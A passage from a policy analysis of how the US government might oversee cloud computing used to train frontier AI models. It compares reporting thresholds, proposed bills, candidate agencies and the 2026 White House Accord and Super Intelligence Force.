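Cloud companies sell privacy along with computing, and customers might switch to foreign providers if they thought their own was spying on them. Egan and Heim respond to this concern that the scheme needs only the type of chips, how they are connected and the hours of use, all of which the provider already knows. Heim and colleagues add that privacy law mainly protects individuals, while these customers are large companies.

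That answer works well for the machine records but less well for the customer's file, which could include the home addresses and birth dates of owners and key staff. It also doesn't cover everything the later paper wants providers to verify. A bill for chips can't show whether a developer ran a required safety test, so unless confidential computing proves reliable, someone would have to inspect the developer's work or take its word. Congress would also have to exempt the reports from the Stored Communications Act.

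The 2024 paper would treat a developer with its own data center as a provider, so that the developer couldn't escape the rules by calling its computing internal. But a company such as Google would then be checking itself. The paper suggests extra outside scrutiny and licenses that such a company could lose. Those measures would work only if inspectors could enter the site, because customer checks add almost nothing when the customer and the provider are the same firm.

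Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer whose needs grow over time reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. These warnings depend heavily on whether providers count measured operations or capacity. In the running example, a 96-day run is split equally between two providers. Each would measure 5 × 10^25 operations, so the first warning would come on the last day. If the providers counted capacity instead, the warnings would come after about 39 and 62 days. With three providers, counting operations would trigger no warning, but counting capacity would still trigger both, the second a few days before the end.

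A provider also can't tell from a warning that the other half of the run exists. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. A developer could defeat a simple comparison by using two subsidiaries, so the providers would have to compare owners. They would also want the Justice Department and the FTC to assure them that they weren't breaking antitrust law, as the agencies have already done for sharing information about cyber threats. Sending every warning to Commerce would be simpler. Congress could also make it a crime to split a training run to avoid a report, as it has done for splitting bank deposits.

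Better training methods cause the most trouble for the scheme, because they let developers build capable models with less computation. Both papers answer that the government should review the threshold regularly. But lowering it far enough to catch a model like DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations, would change who has to comply. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak deliver 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the run would take

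3 × 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 7.5 million seconds, or 87 days.

At $2 per chip per hour, the rental would cost about $4.2 million. Far more companies can afford that than the $138 million for the running example, so the scheme would lose much of its appeal, which is that it burdens only a few very large customers. Heim and colleagues suggest adding other measures of risk, such as the training data or how widely the developer will release the model, but the provider would have to take the developer's word for both.

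### The cloud as a regulated industry

Ramzanali's 2025 blueprint for Vanderbilt University, which includes a sample bill, proposes regulating the cloud much as governments have regulated railroads and telephone companies. Its neutrality rule would require providers to offer similar customers the same access, prices and quality. Providers could not give an AI partner priority access to scarce chips, charge customers for moving their data out, or use private information about a customer to design a competing product. They would also have to publish their prices.

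Besides requiring neutrality, the bill would give cloud companies a year to separate from any business that develops AI models or sells software as a service. Microsoft could not keep both Azure and Office. SpaceX, which rents out chips and trains its own models, would also have to choose between those businesses. The bill covers platform services as well as infrastructure, but the boundary between platform services and software isn't clear. If a court classed paid access to Claude as a platform service, as Synergy Research Group appears to, Anthropic would count as a cloud company and could no longer develop AI models, which is surely unintended.

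Under the ban on volume discounts, a developer that promised to rent 30,000 chips for three years might pay the same hourly price as a startup that rented eight. This would help the startup but give the large developer a reason to build its own data center, which the bill doesn't cover. Ramzanali leaves out fully private clouds because he thinks they don't distort the market in a way that calls for new rules. An AI regulator would lose the outside record of any training that moved to a private data center.

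The FTC would enforce Ramzanali's bill alongside the Justice Department and state attorneys general, and companies harmed by a violation could sue for triple damages. The bill expressly lets the FTC act against common carriers, so a telephone company that sold cloud services couldn't rely on the exclusion in the FTC Act. BIS would have 90 days to finish its 2024 rule on foreign cloud customers but would have to remove the AI training reports, so the government would have better records of who those customers are but no records of what they train. Ramzanali cites civil society groups that considered the reports unworkable and not based on proven risks.

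Cloud companies dispute that they need such rules. When Britain's competition authority criticized the market in 2025, Amazon and Microsoft replied that competition was strong, and Microsoft pointed to record investment and rapid changes brought by AI. The year before, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had stopped charging customers to move their data out if they were leaving altogether. The rise of specialist clouds has since strengthened the industry's argument. Ramzanali argues that shareholders might even gain from separation, because an independent cloud company could win customers that now avoid buying from a competitor. The managers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft apparently disagree, since none of the three has split itself up.

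The table compares the three blueprints with the five powers that a regulator would need.

| Power | Egan and Heim | Heim and colleagues | Ramzanali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Compute providers; in-house computing needs further study | Compute providers, including in-house ones, and developers | Companies that sell infrastructure or platform services |
| Rulemaking | New unit in Commerce | Central authority in Commerce | Mostly in the statute; NIST and BIS fill in details |
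| Compelled reports | High-risk customers | Developers' training runs; violations that providers suspect | No reports on training |
| Inspection | Spot checks and investigations | Spot checks, supported by a chip registry | The FTC's usual investigative powers |
| Penalties | Fines; orders to cut off a customer | Loss of a license; halted runs | Civil penalties, court orders and private lawsuits |

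### Oversight aimed at China

In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a response from a national security perspective to an article by Ramzanali on competition. CNAS agreed that the cloud is critical infrastructure but focused on how little the government knows about what happens there. Providers probably know something about their largest customers, but CNAS calls this "informal awareness" and prefers a structured system of verification and reporting. It worries mainly that China, which is short of chips, could rent the computing power it cannot buy.

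Five months later, the BIS rule on remote access meant that, in practice, many foreign data centers had to check their customers to get American chips. The CNAS argument still applies inside the United States, where a Chinese developer can rent a cluster in Virginia without anyone reporting it. The Remote Access Security Act could let BIS close that gap.

The cheapest way for cloud providers to screen for Chinese customers is to stop checking a customer once it proves to be American. That would not help with AI safety, because a model that can help make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its developer is in California. The same check could serve both purposes if the law also required providers to record how much computation each large customer used, whatever its nationality.

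### Commerce, Energy or a new agency

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for preventing AI from contributing to biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of AI hardware would vet their customers and report large purchases or use. Developers would have to notify the government before training a frontier model. For the split run, officials could compare the developer's total with both providers' records. BIS's September 2024 proposal would have given them only the developer's total.

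The framework left open whether the job should go to Commerce, the Energy Department, a group drawn from several agencies or a new agency. In December 2024, the senators introduced a bill that would have given the job to a new AI Safety Review Office in Commerce. The bill lapsed a few weeks later, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called for an independent body to license advanced AI. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would instead have the Energy Department run a testing program. A developer could not deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless it took part in the program, and officials could demand the model's code, training data and weights. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Over 96 days that comes to $96 million, about 70% of the rental cost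 in the running example, so even a large developer would take the penalty seriously.

But the bill puts its duties on developers, so if a developer claimed its model had stayed just under 10^26 operations, the department would have no routine reports from cloud companies to check the claim against. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse in January.

Commerce has the most relevant experience. BIS understands the chip trade and already investigates and fines companies, and NIST houses a center that tests AI models with their developers. However, the department exists largely to promote American business. It has also left two proposed rules on AI computing unfinished, and officials outside the department wrote the AI computing rule that BIS issued in November 2026.

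The Energy Department runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and its laboratories design nuclear weapons. It therefore has engineers who understand large clusters and staff who are used to guarding secrets, but little experience supervising technology companies. It also promotes the use of AI in science, which could conflict with a regulator's job. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, partly because critics thought it couldn't do both properly.

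A new agency would have no existing mission to protect. The Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced in 2023, would have created one for large digital platforms, and Ramzanali thinks the bill's conflict-of-interest rules would probably have applied to the three largest cloud companies. But new agencies take time to set up; the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010. FinCEN, which Egan and Heim use as a model, had $229 million and funding for 350 staff in the 2024 federal budget. An AI agency overseeing a few dozen companies could be much smaller, but it would have to compete with them for engineers.

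Commerce is probably the most practical choice if Congress gives it new powers. Those powers matter more than the choice of department, because neither Commerce nor Energy can now routinely send inspectors into a private data center to count a developer's computing operations. The November 2026 House bill to create an investigations board inside CISA would not grant those powers either.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

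The Trump administration has avoided creating a regulator. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the accord calls for its signatories to assess risks, monitor their models' abilities and behavior, and let outsiders review their work. Signing was voluntary, and the accord appears to have no legal force. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies, are not among the six. Google and SpaceX, xAI's parent, also rent out computing power, but published descriptions of the accord mention checks on models but not on cloud customers.

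Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Most reports also name Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026).

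The group's job is to coordinate federal policy, and Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration isn't presenting it as a conventional regulator. The group has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the government's role. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) says the group will also review how companies report breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. Clayton has said the group will consider what Congress might do as well, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*.

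Trump has not said what powers the Force will have, and he couldn't give it power to fine or inspect private companies just by announcing it. It can use only the powers its members' agencies have. The FTC has the most to contribute, but the commission would have to issue any order under its own statute. The director of national intelligence coordinates the spy agencies and has no general authority to question an American company about its models. The Pentagon can put conditions in its contracts, and Kupor's office manages federal staff.

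None of the four officials is from BIS, the agency that knows most about AI chips. The Treasury, which helped write the export rule on rented computing, is represented if Bessent is a member. His presence would probably matter more to a cloud company than that of anyone else on the list except Ferguson.

Neither the accord nor the Force can therefore require a report on the run of 10^26 operations. If a developer claimed to follow the accord and didn't, the FTC might be able to treat that claim as deceptive, but it couldn't use the same argument against a cloud company that had promised nothing.

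### The case against a central regulator

El Cronista reports that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, even though some industry leaders asked for it in the weeks before the announcement. Clayton's reason, he told the Wall Street Journal, is that "the risk of not being first is high." This is a serious argument against making developers wait for a license, but a much weaker one against requiring reports, which developers can file while a training run continues. The quarterly reports that BIS proposed in 2024 would have cost firms of this size very little.

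Others object that the danger of AI depends on how people use it. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an agency to license powerful models, while IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate risky uses instead. On this view, health regulators should deal with medical AI and bank examiners with lending software, because they know those fields far better than a new agency would. That argument is persuasive for a faulty diagnosis or a biased loan decision, but it doesn't help with something like the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI apparently had no duty to report to any federal agency.

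A central regulator might also end up serving the companies it regulates. Only a few firms know how to train a frontier model, so officials would depend on them for advice. Large developers can also afford compliance costs that might ruin a smaller rival. Egan and Heim acknowledge this danger and suggest bringing in outside experts. A high threshold also protects small developers, but that protection would shrink each time the government lowered the threshold to keep up with better training methods.

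If an agency could cut off a company's computing power, a president could use it against a developer that had criticized him or whose chatbot gave answers he disliked. Foreign spies would also want the agency's files, which would show where the largest clusters are and how developers protect their models. Heim and colleagues would give developers a way to appeal. Congress could go further and require a court order before officials stopped a run, except in an emergency.

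Strict American rules could also drive customers to foreign clouds. Egan and Heim propose an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. As a last resort, they propose withholding American chips from countries that refuse to cooperate. That threat is strong while developers everywhere want Nvidia's chips, but it will weaken if Chinese chips catch up.

Most of these objections concern the power to license models or stop training runs, and collecting reports requires neither. In banking, FinCEN receives reports of suspicious transactions, while the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC conduct most bank examinations. Congress could similarly give one office the authority to collect reports from developers and compute providers and check them on site, while the agencies that already regulate the uses of AI continue to do so. That office could add up the two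 halves of a split training run without deciding whether anyone may train the model.
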